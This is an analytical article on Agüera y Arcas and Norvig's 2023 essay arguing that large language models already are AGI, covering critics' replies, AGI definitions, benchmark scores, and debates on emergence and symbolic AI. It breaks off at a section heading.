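# "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here": Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 argument and the replies to it

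## What the essay claims and how it argues from generality

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in the magazine Noema in October 2023. They argued that the large language models of that year already had the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that people would recognize them decades later as the first true examples of it. Agüera y Arcas was then a vice president at Google Research, where he led an organization that did basic research and product development in AI. Norvig, a former director of research at Google who had moved to Stanford, wrote the field's most widely used textbook with Stuart Russell.

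A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A chatbot answers a question by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. Engineers build or train narrow AI for one task or a fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess. AGI is AI that can handle a very wide range of cognitive tasks, though the parties dispute how wide the range must be and how well the AI must perform. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, defined AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

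Agüera y Arcas and Norvig name ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude as frontier models, the usual term for the most capable models of their time. Morris and colleagues take them to mean the versions in use in mid-2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. What models could do in 2025 or 2026 bears on the essay's forecast but does not show whether its claim was true when it appeared.

### The argument in premises

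The essay does not number its steps. In order, they run as follows.

1. Earlier AI systems did only the tasks that their designers set for them.
2. Frontier models do a wide range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody trained them.
3. That breadth, or generality, is the defining property of AGI.
4. The flaws that remain are matters of degree, as the flaws of the first general-purpose computer were.

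If all four hold, frontier models are AGI in an early and faulty form.

The examples for premise 1 run from the 1970s to the 2010s. MYCIN, which Ted Shortliffe developed at Stanford, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. SYSTRAN did machine translation, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. Later neural networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo, solved problems that hand-written rules had failed to solve, but each still did only one job. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count even multitask learning, in which one model trains on several tasks, as narrow, because the engineers chose the tasks. On their account, whether a system is general depends on whether its list of tasks is open or closed, not on how many tasks the list contains.

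Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that general intelligence should be judged on a multidimensional scorecard rather than with a single yes or no, yet they also see a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. These claims are compatible if the discontinuity is a difference in who sets the tasks, and the scorecard measures how well the system then does them.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went through the essay line by line in a podcast episode of 23 October 2023, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. Hanna disputes the history behind premise 1. She says that MYCIN's makers saw it as a general-purpose technology, and that chess became a stand-in for intelligence as a whole. This is a fair correction about people's hopes, but Deep Blue could still only play chess. Bender objects that language models also learn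 by supervision, since training compares each predicted word with the word that actually came next. She is right about the mechanism, but the essay's contrast with supervised systems still holds in a weaker form, because ordinary text supplies the answers and nobody has to label thousands of summaries before a model can summarize. Hanna notes that a great deal of human labelling remains, such as when workers rate a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour the better ones.

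### Five kinds of generality

For premise 2 the essay offers five respects in which frontier models are general. Bender and Hanna answer each of them.

| Kind | Claim about the models of 2023 | Reply of Bender and Hanna |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | The training text covers any topic that people have written about online. | Plausible text on every topic is mimicry, which need not be worth anything. |
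| Tasks | The models answer questions, summarize, translate, transcribe speech, write stories, do customer support and call on other services. | Most of these are one task under several names. |
| Modalities | The most popular models work with images and text, some with audio and video, and a few connect to robots. In principle they can handle any known sense or kind of movement. | This is a promise about future systems, with nothing on how well present ones work. |
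| Languages | Large models converse in dozens of languages and translate even between pairs for which the training data has no example translations. | Some translation may well come out, but nobody should rely on it where accuracy matters. |
| Instructability | The models pick up a new task from the prompt. | The ability rests on massive earlier training. |

The essay's argument depends mostly on instructability, because a system could cover many topics and languages and still do only what its designers had planned. To argue that the list of tasks a model can attempt is open-ended, the essay relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without further training. The user may show the model several pairs of inputs and outputs before giving it a new input (few-shot learning) or only describe the task (zero-shot learning). Agüera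 y Arcas and Norvig call in-context learning a "meta-task" because it extends what a model can attempt from anything in its training text to anything a user can describe.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's example of a zero-shot prompt defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of words that are opposites and have the same number of letters, then asks for some. To answer, a model has to take the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the prompt, find pairs of opposites and keep only those of equal length. "Push" and "pull" qualify, as do "love" and "hate". "Hot" and "cold" don't, because "cold" has one more letter, but a system that merely repeated familiar opposites would probably offer them. The length condition is awkward for language models because they process text as word fragments rather than single letters. The essay gives the prompt without any model's answer, so the example explains in-context learning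 but doesn't show how well the models of 2023 did it.

The example also helps clarify what "novel" means. Opposites and letter counts are both common in ordinary text, and only their combination is new. This is a modest kind of novelty, but many human tasks are novel in the same way. It is hard for outsiders to prove that a task is novel even in this sense. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), pointed out that outsiders do not know how many law school exams were in GPT-4's training data. A tester can largely avoid this problem by making up a new definition, at least until someone publishes it.

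In a 2026 interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, Agüera y Arcas said he was persuaded by his 2021 conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the public could not yet use. He recalled that it wrote short, working computer functions that were not in its training data and could apply a term he had just defined. He calls LaMDA "really dumb" beside later models, but he saw no remaining difference in kind between it and general intelligence. This is one insider's recollection. It supports premise 2 better than premise 3, because it shows a system doing tasks nobody had set it in advance but leaves open whether that is enough to call the system generally intelligent.

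### The ENIAC analogy

Premise 4 rests on a comparison with ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945. Earlier calculating machines such as the Differential Analyzer suited one class of problem. ENIAC was general-purpose because it could carry out instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them according to a condition. Today's computers far exceed it in speed, memory, reliability and ease of use, but people still regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare narrow AI to the Differential Analyzer and the frontier models of 2023 to ENIAC. The models' invented court cases and wrong sums then correspond to ENIAC's small memory and slowness. They write that removing every such flaw would take an artificial superintelligence, "a whole other project".

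Norvig restated the comparison in November 2025 on the podcast Digital Disruption, in the episode *AGI Is Here*. He said that ENIAC and its late-1940s successors were "terrible computers by today's standards". But he added that a machine with sequential and conditional instructions and a memory it can read and write is as general as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, and that nothing can be more general. He dates the corresponding change in AI to about 2022, when engineers went from building programs for Go or image recognition to building programs that do things their inventors never thought of.

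In the same interview he says that he does not much like the term AGI, which has no clear definition, and that he expects no single moment of arrival. If a 2025 chatbot had appeared in 1990, he argues, everybody would have said that AGI was here, but people got it gradually and so they resist the label. He would rather ask how to make the systems more reliable and safer. He does not withdraw the essay's claim, but the claim matters less because by 2025 one of its two authors thought the label had little practical use.

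The analogy holds only if the flaws of frontier models don't limit their generality. A computer can be universal even if it is slow, but not if it lacks a conditional instruction. If frontier models failed at whole classes of cognitive task for reasons that would also apply to better versions of the same design, they would be more like the Differential Analyzer.

### Does a language model have anything like universality?

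A computer's generality is a provable formal property. Turing described a universal machine that, given a coded description of any other Turing machine and that machine's input, produces the same output. One proof covers every possible program. Real computers have finite memory, so they meet the definition only in an idealized sense, but the idealization is exact and everyone agrees on it.

The essay's corresponding claim is that frontier models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that humans can do, provided the task can be posed and answered in natural language and performance on it can be quantified. This claim is a generalization from cases, not a theorem, and both "competently" and "pretty much" leave room for exceptions. Testers can sample an open-ended range of tasks, as examiners do with people, so Bender and Hanna go too far when they conclude that nobody can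 test an "everything machine" at all. But a sample can only make the essay's claim more or less likely, whereas Turing's proof covered every case.

Elsewhere the essay appeals to mathematical results showing that suitable neural networks can perform the same calculations as any program, and can learn to approximate any computable function as closely as one likes. These results establish what some network could do, but reveal little about what a particular network can do after its training. Agüera y Arcas accepts this distinction. He answered "Exactly" when the Poggio Lab interviewer remarked that being a universal approximator does not show what a system will learn in practice.

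A closer counterpart to Turing's result appeared a year after the essay. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, studied the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They proved that a single transformer of fixed size exists such that, for every computable function φ, there is a prompt π with which the model gets φ right on every input *x*:

readout(generate(π · tokenize(*x*))) = φ(*x*)

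Here "tokenize" and "readout" are simple translations into and out of the model's alphabet. The same transformer works for all functions, and each function has one prompt that works for all its inputs. To prove this by construction, one writes the function as a list of instructions for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine can move left or right, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a zero (or a one), or halt. The prompt encodes the list. The transformer then carries out the instructions, using the text it produces as working memory to record its progress. Without this record, the chain of thought, a transformer cannot even determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The overhead is small, since a computation that takes a Turing machine *t* steps needs at most on the order of *t* log *t* steps of written work.

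So prompting can be universal in Turing's sense, but this result is much weaker than the essay's claim. Qiu and colleagues chose the network's weights by hand, assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention (the operation by which a transformer weighs earlier words), and put no limit on the length of the output. Their prompt is also a program, so whoever writes it must already know how to do the task, whereas a ChatGPT user only says what the task is.

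If universality in Turing's sense were enough for AGI, ENIAC would have been an AGI, and so would every phone. The change by 2023 was that people could often get a model to do a task by describing it, without supplying a method. This supports the essay better than the ENIAC comparison does, but it is an observation about how models behave, and it is less conclusive than the comparison with Turing machines makes it seem.

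The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a related complaint in February 2026, in a comment under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous. He was responding to other writers, who had argued in Nature that current models are generally intelligent. Easwaran writes that Turing had a clear idea of universality for computation, but that it is not at all clear he would have applied it to intelligence. Intelligent behaviour suits its circumstances, which presumably includes being quick enough. A universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and any intelligence it shows may belong to the program that someone fed into it.

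Easwaran also considers the best-known attempt to define universal intelligence directly, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They score an agent by its expected success *V* in every computable environment μ, and weight each environment by its simplicity:

score = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(μ)

where *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this score as its formal notion of progress in AI, though only as a hypothetical quantity, since nobody can compute *K* in general. For Easwaran the trouble is in the weights. An agent counts as universally intelligent only relative to some distribution over problems, and unless one distribution is objectively correct, nothing could be universally intelligent in the sense that Legg and Hutter define. He thinks much talk of general intelligence illegitimately mixes Turing's universality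 with whatever sort of intelligence humans have. People are clearly more general than thermostats. Between people and some animals, corporations or neural networks, he sees only "different ranges of generality".

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying that people seem general to themselves because they can only apprehend problems they can think of. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He said that brains and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines", able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data (The Decoder, 2025, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). LeCun's objection does little to weaken the 2023 essay, which considers only tasks that humans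 can do. Hassabis's reply does not support it much either, because he evidently does not think theoretical generality is enough to make a model AGI. A month later, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

### From breadth to AGI

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the least support to premise 3, that breadth is what makes something AGI. They appeal to the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence", which Bender calls a cop-out. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but want to measure performance as well. Breadth is also a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, distinguish five levels of generality, while Morris and colleagues have only "narrow" and "general". On a graded scale, anyone who says models have "achieved" generality needs to specify the level.

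Marcus and Davis attack the inference with counterexamples. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and became a place to shop. Neither is an AGI, so usefulness far beyond an original purpose cannot be sufficient. The natural answer is that a graphics chip does a new job only after programmers have written new software for it, while a language model takes on the new job when a user describes it. I find that answer convincing as far as it goes, but

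 it comes at a price, because ENIAC also did nothing new until someone had programmed it. In this respect ENIAC resembles the graphics chip more than it resembles ChatGPT, and whoever rescues premise 3 in this way has to lean less on the analogy behind premise 4.

Marcus and Davis also object to the phrase "most important parts". They argue that nobody can know what AGI requires until researchers have achieved it. AGI might turn out to depend on planning with detailed models of the world that the system maintains over time, and the key ingredients for that may not exist yet. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "part" means. If the parts are components of a finished future machine, the objection is sound, because nobody in 2023 could have ranked them. If they are features of the concept of AGI, one can rank them in advance, just as one can know that a general-purpose computer must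 be programmable before anyone has built one. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig need the second reading, so their claim is no stronger than their definition of AGI.

Norvig has since told Digital Disruption that models need better reasoning of certain kinds and a better connection to the physical world. Agüera y Arcas has told the Poggio Lab that a longer prompt had not proved to be a substitute for long-term memory. Both still consider the models general and treat these gaps as things to improve, while Marcus and Davis would call them evidence that the models are not general.

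Marcus and Davis add that if language models were AGI, everybody would use them for everything, whereas in 2023 most work in robotics, planning and game playing used other methods. This is the weakest of their points, because people are the standard example of general intelligence and they also use tools such as calculators.

Bender and Hanna dispute the range of tasks that the essay credits to language models. They say that answering questions, telling stories, summarizing, explaining and doing customer support are all the same task of taking a string of text and providing a likely continuation, and that the variety lies in how people interpret the output. They borrow a distinction from the computational linguist David Schlangen, who separates a task's description in words ("translate from Japanese to Thai") from its definition by a data set of inputs and expected outputs. The essay gives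 only brief descriptions and leaves readers to imagine the data.

One reply is that a shared format does not make a single ability. Every written exam consists of putting words on paper, and a universal computer only executes instructions. Agüera y Arcas makes a stronger claim in *What is Intelligence?* (2025), where he argues that prediction and intelligence are equivalent, so a system that continues any text well enough must have whatever abilities the text calls for. Even if the two are not equivalent, continuing a proof correctly takes more than continuing a greeting. The reader also doesn't always supply the meaning, since a computer function runs or fails regardless of how anyone interprets it. The demand for data still stands, because a list of task names doesn't show how well a model does any of them.

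Hanna objects that the term "zero-shot" hides the massive training before the prompt, along with any errors and biases the model picked up from it. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig openly state the scale of that training, hundreds of gigabytes of text, and "zero" counts only the examples in the prompt. A person who follows a new instruction also draws on years of earlier learning. Still, Hanna's point limits what a successful answer can show. A model that produces good equiantonyms has combined material that was abundant in its training text, and it may do much worse where that text was sparse.

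Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why most commentators are reluctant to speak of AGI: healthy scepticism about the metrics, ideological commitment to other theories or techniques, devotion to human or biological exceptionalism, and concern about the economic consequences.

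## How good a general system must be, and how to measure it

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call only the first of these reasons, doubt about metrics, healthy. That doubt applies to their own boldest claim, that frontier models "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, describe in words and score. The essay gives no standard of competence, and the claim needs one because a model that attempts everything and gets most of it wrong is general but not competent.

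Marcus and Davis answered with a list of things the models of October 2023 could not do. The models could not multiply five-digit numbers, and they did not reliably follow the rules of chess. They made up facts in biographies. They were weak at planning, as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati had shown, and they could not competently read and understand a full-length book.

Multiplication is a better example than cross-examining a hostile witness, which is also on the list. People can multiply, the question and answer are both text, and the answer is right or wrong, so multiplication meets every condition in the essay's sentence. Cross-examination has no agreed score, so the sentence arguably excludes it. The chess example bears on the essay's case for generality, which depends on a model being able to do a task when a prompt describes it. Marcus and Davis note that the training text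 presumably explains the rules of chess explicitly. If a model has read those rules and still breaks them, describing a task in a prompt may not be enough to get it done.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not deny such failures. The two sides disagree about how much failure is compatible with "competently" and how many exceptions "pretty much any" allows.

Marcus and Davis asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to popularize the term AGI, whether he accepted the argument. They report that he said the essay set a lower standard than his own, which is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They add that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was at least as annoyed as they were by the essay's condescension. The essay also doesn't state its own standard, so nobody can say how much lower it is. But others had lowered the standard too. In Science five months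 after the essay, Mitchell (2024) described how the goal had already shrunk. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted machines that could do any work a man can do, but later definitions kept only "cognitive tasks" after folding laundry turned out to be harder for machines than chess.

### Scoring breadth and competence separately

Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (November 2023) with Morris and other colleagues, and the paper discusses the essay by name. They object that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet good enough, however general it is. They therefore rate breadth and performance separately. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and the higher levels require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and better performance than any human. A general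 system receives a given rating only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks.

On this scale ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 were "Emerging AGI". They reached the Competent level at short essays and simple coding, but not at mathematics or tasks that depend on factual accuracy. So Morris and colleagues call the 2023 models AGI, with a qualifier, but reject the claim that they perform "competently". The ratings are approximate because Morris and colleagues had no standard set of tasks to base them on.

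In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, supplied tasks and a numerical score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores, and which divides intelligence into broad abilities made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests of these abilities for machines and gave each of ten broad abilities a tenth of the total score, so 100% means AGI.

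| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

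GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning, in the fourth row, counts most against the essay. On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying only on learned habits, which is close to what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant when they said that frontier models handle novel tasks competently. However, the marks are coarse. Planning, for example, is worth a single point, so a zero there could hide partial ability.

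The total depends on choices that the theory doesn't settle. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage would still get nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. If memory is a requirement, GPT-5's total of 57% is irrelevant. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines as in people. Psychologists validated the tests on humans, whose abilities tend to be correlated, and a language model may pass an item in a very different way.

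### Exams, fluency and partial credit

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig raise a similar doubt about exams. When a person passes a well-made law exam, the examiners can assume competence at many related tasks that the exam left out. The same inference fails for a model when developers have tuned it narrowly to the kinds of question on the test, as they often do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and say that models able to pass the qualifying exams for law and medicine are not fully qualified lawyers or doctors. This is sensible, but it weakens their own claim. If exam results don't carry over to related tasks, they are poor evidence of competence at "pretty much any" task, and the essay contains no better evidence.

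Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also warn against mistaking fluency for intelligence. They call this the Chauncey Gardiner effect, after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously because he looks like someone they should take seriously. Bender agrees with the warning but thinks they have fallen for the effect themselves.

Their third doubt is about sudden jumps in test scores. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it from the smaller models' scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gets each digit of an answer right with probability

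*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so *p* rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If the answer has *L* digits and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*, while the expected number of wrong digits is *L*(1 − *p*). For five digits the two measures look like this:

| Chance that each digit is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
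|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Testers who mark only whole answers find that one model can hardly add at all and a somewhat larger one usually can, but they would see steady progress as models get larger if they gave credit for each correct digit.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on models in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits instead of by exact answers, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They admit that errors in neighbouring digits are not independent, but the formula still matched the general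 shape of the results.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a well-known example, three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If the answers have three digits and the errors are independent, the formula implies that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits right. Accuracy per digit therefore rose by roughly 19 percentage points for each doubling in size between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so the apparent leap is, if anything, a slight slowdown. Three models are too few to settle the matter, and Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies question how generally gains are smooth. Quanta Magazine also reported that some scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

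Partial credit helps researchers predict how the next model will perform, but it doesn't help someone who needs a correct sum. A model that gets each digit right 95% of the time will get nearly a quarter of five-digit answers wrong. All-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure reliability, which Marcus has long included in his definition of AGI.

### Continuous intelligence and the break between narrow and general

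Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude from the arithmetic example that "general intelligence is continuous", and that fears of superintelligence or consciousness suddenly emerging are doubtful. Earlier in the essay they found a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. These claims can both be true if the discontinuity is between designs. Deep Blue would not have started taking instructions in English if IBM had made it bigger, whereas a language model of any size accepts whatever a user types. The experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues compare larger and smaller models of the same design, so they cannot test for a discontinuity between designs or show that general intelligence as a whole is continuous.

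In-context learning, the ability that is supposed to make language models general, raises the same difficulty. Krakauer and colleagues mention a proposal that many apparently emergent abilities come from in-context learning improving predictably as models grow. If so, a small language model already has a little of this ability, and generality doesn't begin at any particular size.

Agüera y Arcas has since accepted this consequence. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Scientific American in September 2026. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he treats the level of intelligence as a second dimension, independent of generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate. This position is consistent and keeps the discontinuity. But a barely articulate system does not perform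 competently at nearly every language task, so in 2026 he is claiming only breadth and has given up the boldest claim of 2023.

The essay also sets up a false choice when it describes continuity as "more is more" as opposed to "more is different". Krakauer and colleagues point out that emergence in physics doesn't require a sudden jump. Physicists can describe a large body of water by its pressure and flow while ignoring single molecules, and this new description is what makes the water "different", even if someone filled the tank gradually. Smooth test scores are therefore compatible with a real change in how a model works inside, but they aren't evidence of one.

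### The untestability objection

Bender and Hanna reject the search for better metrics. Their earlier paper with the computer scientist Deb Raji, about benchmarks that people misread as tests of general ability, was inspired by a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. In the podcast, Bender says that a machine for everything is untestable by definition. She adds that critics who find fault with a test need not propose a replacement, because the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the extraordinary claim.

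A law exam can sample legal work because examiners know roughly what lawyers do. Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can list all the tasks a general intelligence could do, so a score of 90% on "any information task" has no clear meaning. They propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, and they would call a system general for practical purposes once its remaining failures are too odd to matter. They leave the pass mark open. This approach is workable if people who expect the system to fail help choose the new tasks, which is roughly what Marcus and Davis did.

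Bender is right that the burden of proof is on Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, since they made the claim and offered little evidence of competence. But her two points are hard to reconcile, because asking for proof is pointless if no test could ever count in favour of the claim.

### The record since 2023

The clearest progress on the 2023 list is in planning and handling long documents. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no credit for planning and two points out of three for reading, partly because it could not take in long texts. They gave GPT-5 full marks for both.

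Multiplication is harder to judge. GPT-4 already had full marks for arithmetic on the same scale, but the sample question is about buying bags of pens, which is much simpler than multiplying five-digit numbers. Later models can also hand a calculation to another program. Whether that counts depends on the rules of the test, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether benchmarks should allow tools. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at avoiding made-up facts, and both scored zero out of four. The GPT-5 score dates from October 2025 and does not cover the models of late 2026.

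The models improved a great deal at mathematics as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no marks for geometry or calculus, but gave GPT-5 full marks in all five branches they tested. Wrong answers in mathematics are easier to catch than invented events in a biography, which may partly explain why the models improved so much more at mathematics than at avoiding invention.

In September 2026 two executives claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived with a model trained on 100,000 of his company's chips, as Roytburg reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It compares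 Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. The review also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. For example, OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only formalized and verified it.

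Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan, and people can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It reports 99.9% in a second setup, where the software also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the second, so nearly half of the higher score depended on how the testers handled its memory. Even so, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand. The games differ from chess, but Astra's play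 shows the kind of rule-following and planning that Marcus and Davis had found missing.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but said the ARC result did not prove AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability is, and he expected the model to perform best where answers can be checked. In 2024 he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on AI's performance on ten tasks, and they count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. As far as he knew in early September, no AI had managed even one. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Both men spoke within days of the release, so their comments were more predictions than findings.

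Astra's abilities, whatever they are, do not show that the models of 2023 were good enough to count as AGI. GPT-5's ability to plan did not make GPT-4 able to plan, just as later computers did not make ENIAC faster. Later progress does support the essay's forecast that the flaws would shrink, and it is evidence against the view that the failures of 2023 were permanent limits of AI. But Huang's claim for Astra, that AGI arrived in September 2026, contradicts the essay's claim that it was already here in October 2023, unless he uses "AGI" in a different sense from the essay.

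## Whether intelligence needs symbols, meaning or a particular mechanism

Some critics would not accept even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because they object to how language models work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute this resistance to ideological commitment to rival theories of intelligence. The rival theory they discuss most is symbolic AI, or "Good Old-Fashioned AI".

Symbolic AI rests on the physical symbol system hypothesis, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 claim that a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. On this view, symbols stand for ideas, and thinking consists of manipulating the symbols by the rules of logic. In the essay's example, the words "chair" and "red" stand for ideas, "the chair is red" combines them into a statement, and the system can then infer that the chair is not blue.

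Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give two reasons why systems of this kind stayed brittle. The first is that words such as "red" and "chair" have only approximate definitions, and this vagueness causes more problems as tasks become more complex. The second is that very few inferences hold in every case. A rule that a red chair is not blue fails when a chair is both colours. A programmer can restrict the rule to chairs of one colour, but then has to specify whether the legs or a faded patch count, and there are always more exceptions. This history is good evidence that hand-written rules are not sufficient for general intelligence, but much weaker evidence that symbols are unnecessary.

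Bender and Hanna also dispute the essay's history. The essay describes decades of failed efforts to reach AGI by combining programming with linguistics. Bender answers that many of the people involved were building language technology and had no interest in AGI.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that language models differ profoundly from people in how they reason and use language, and that these differences leave the models with "ineradicable defects". Marcus's position is more moderate than the word "ideological" suggests, and it is an engineering claim that evidence could overturn. He allows that neural networks may be part of the solution but thinks robust AI also needs "the machinery of symbol manipulation", and he treats the models' failures as signs of a flaw in the approach.

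Evidence did overturn similar expectations that Norvig and Agüera y Arcas once held. Norvig told Digital Disruption that when he was a graduate student in the 1980s, he and his colleagues thought they could handle the linguistics and that the hard part would be whatever goes on in the head. Engineers then trained models with little built-in structure on billions of words, "and it worked". Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that in 2015 he still expected general intelligence to need a special ingredient, or "pixie dust". He now thinks even the transformer is not special, because other large networks with enough context work in much the same way.

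### What neural networks can represent and what they can learn

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply to the symbolists that neural networks can do anything a computer can do, and that they readily learn discrete or symbolic representations during training. If so, nobody has to build the symbols in, and Marcus would have to argue that learned symbols are less dependable than built-in ones. For example, a network may learn a method of multiplying that works for most numbers but not all, while a conventional program that multiplies by rule gets every product right.

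The other is the claim about approximating any computable function. The standard theorem behind claims of this kind concerns continuous functions. For any such function *f* on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε greater than zero, there is a network *g* such that

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in the range.

The theorem guarantees that *g* exists, but it sets no practical limit on how large *g* must be and gives no method for finding *g* from examples. The essay conflates the existence of *g* with the ability to learn it when it says that a network, given example inputs and outputs, "can learn to approximate" the function.

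If a task requires a yes or no answer to a string of 30 binary digits, there are 2^30 possible strings, or about 1.07 billion. A million training examples cover fewer than one in a thousand of them, and a network can fit those examples perfectly whatever the correct answers to the rest are. If it also gets the rest right, that is because the task has some regularity of a kind that the network's design and training happen to favour. Each extra digit doubles the number of strings, so there are soon too many to cover by adding training data.

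Large networks evidently pick up regularities in language, but researchers learned this by experiment, not from a theorem. The theorem therefore rebuts only the claim that neural networks cannot in principle compute what a symbolic program computes. It is not evidence that training on text produces general intelligence. A network could even satisfy the theorem by storing a separate answer for each small region of inputs, much like a lookup table.

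### Prescriptive and empirical criticism

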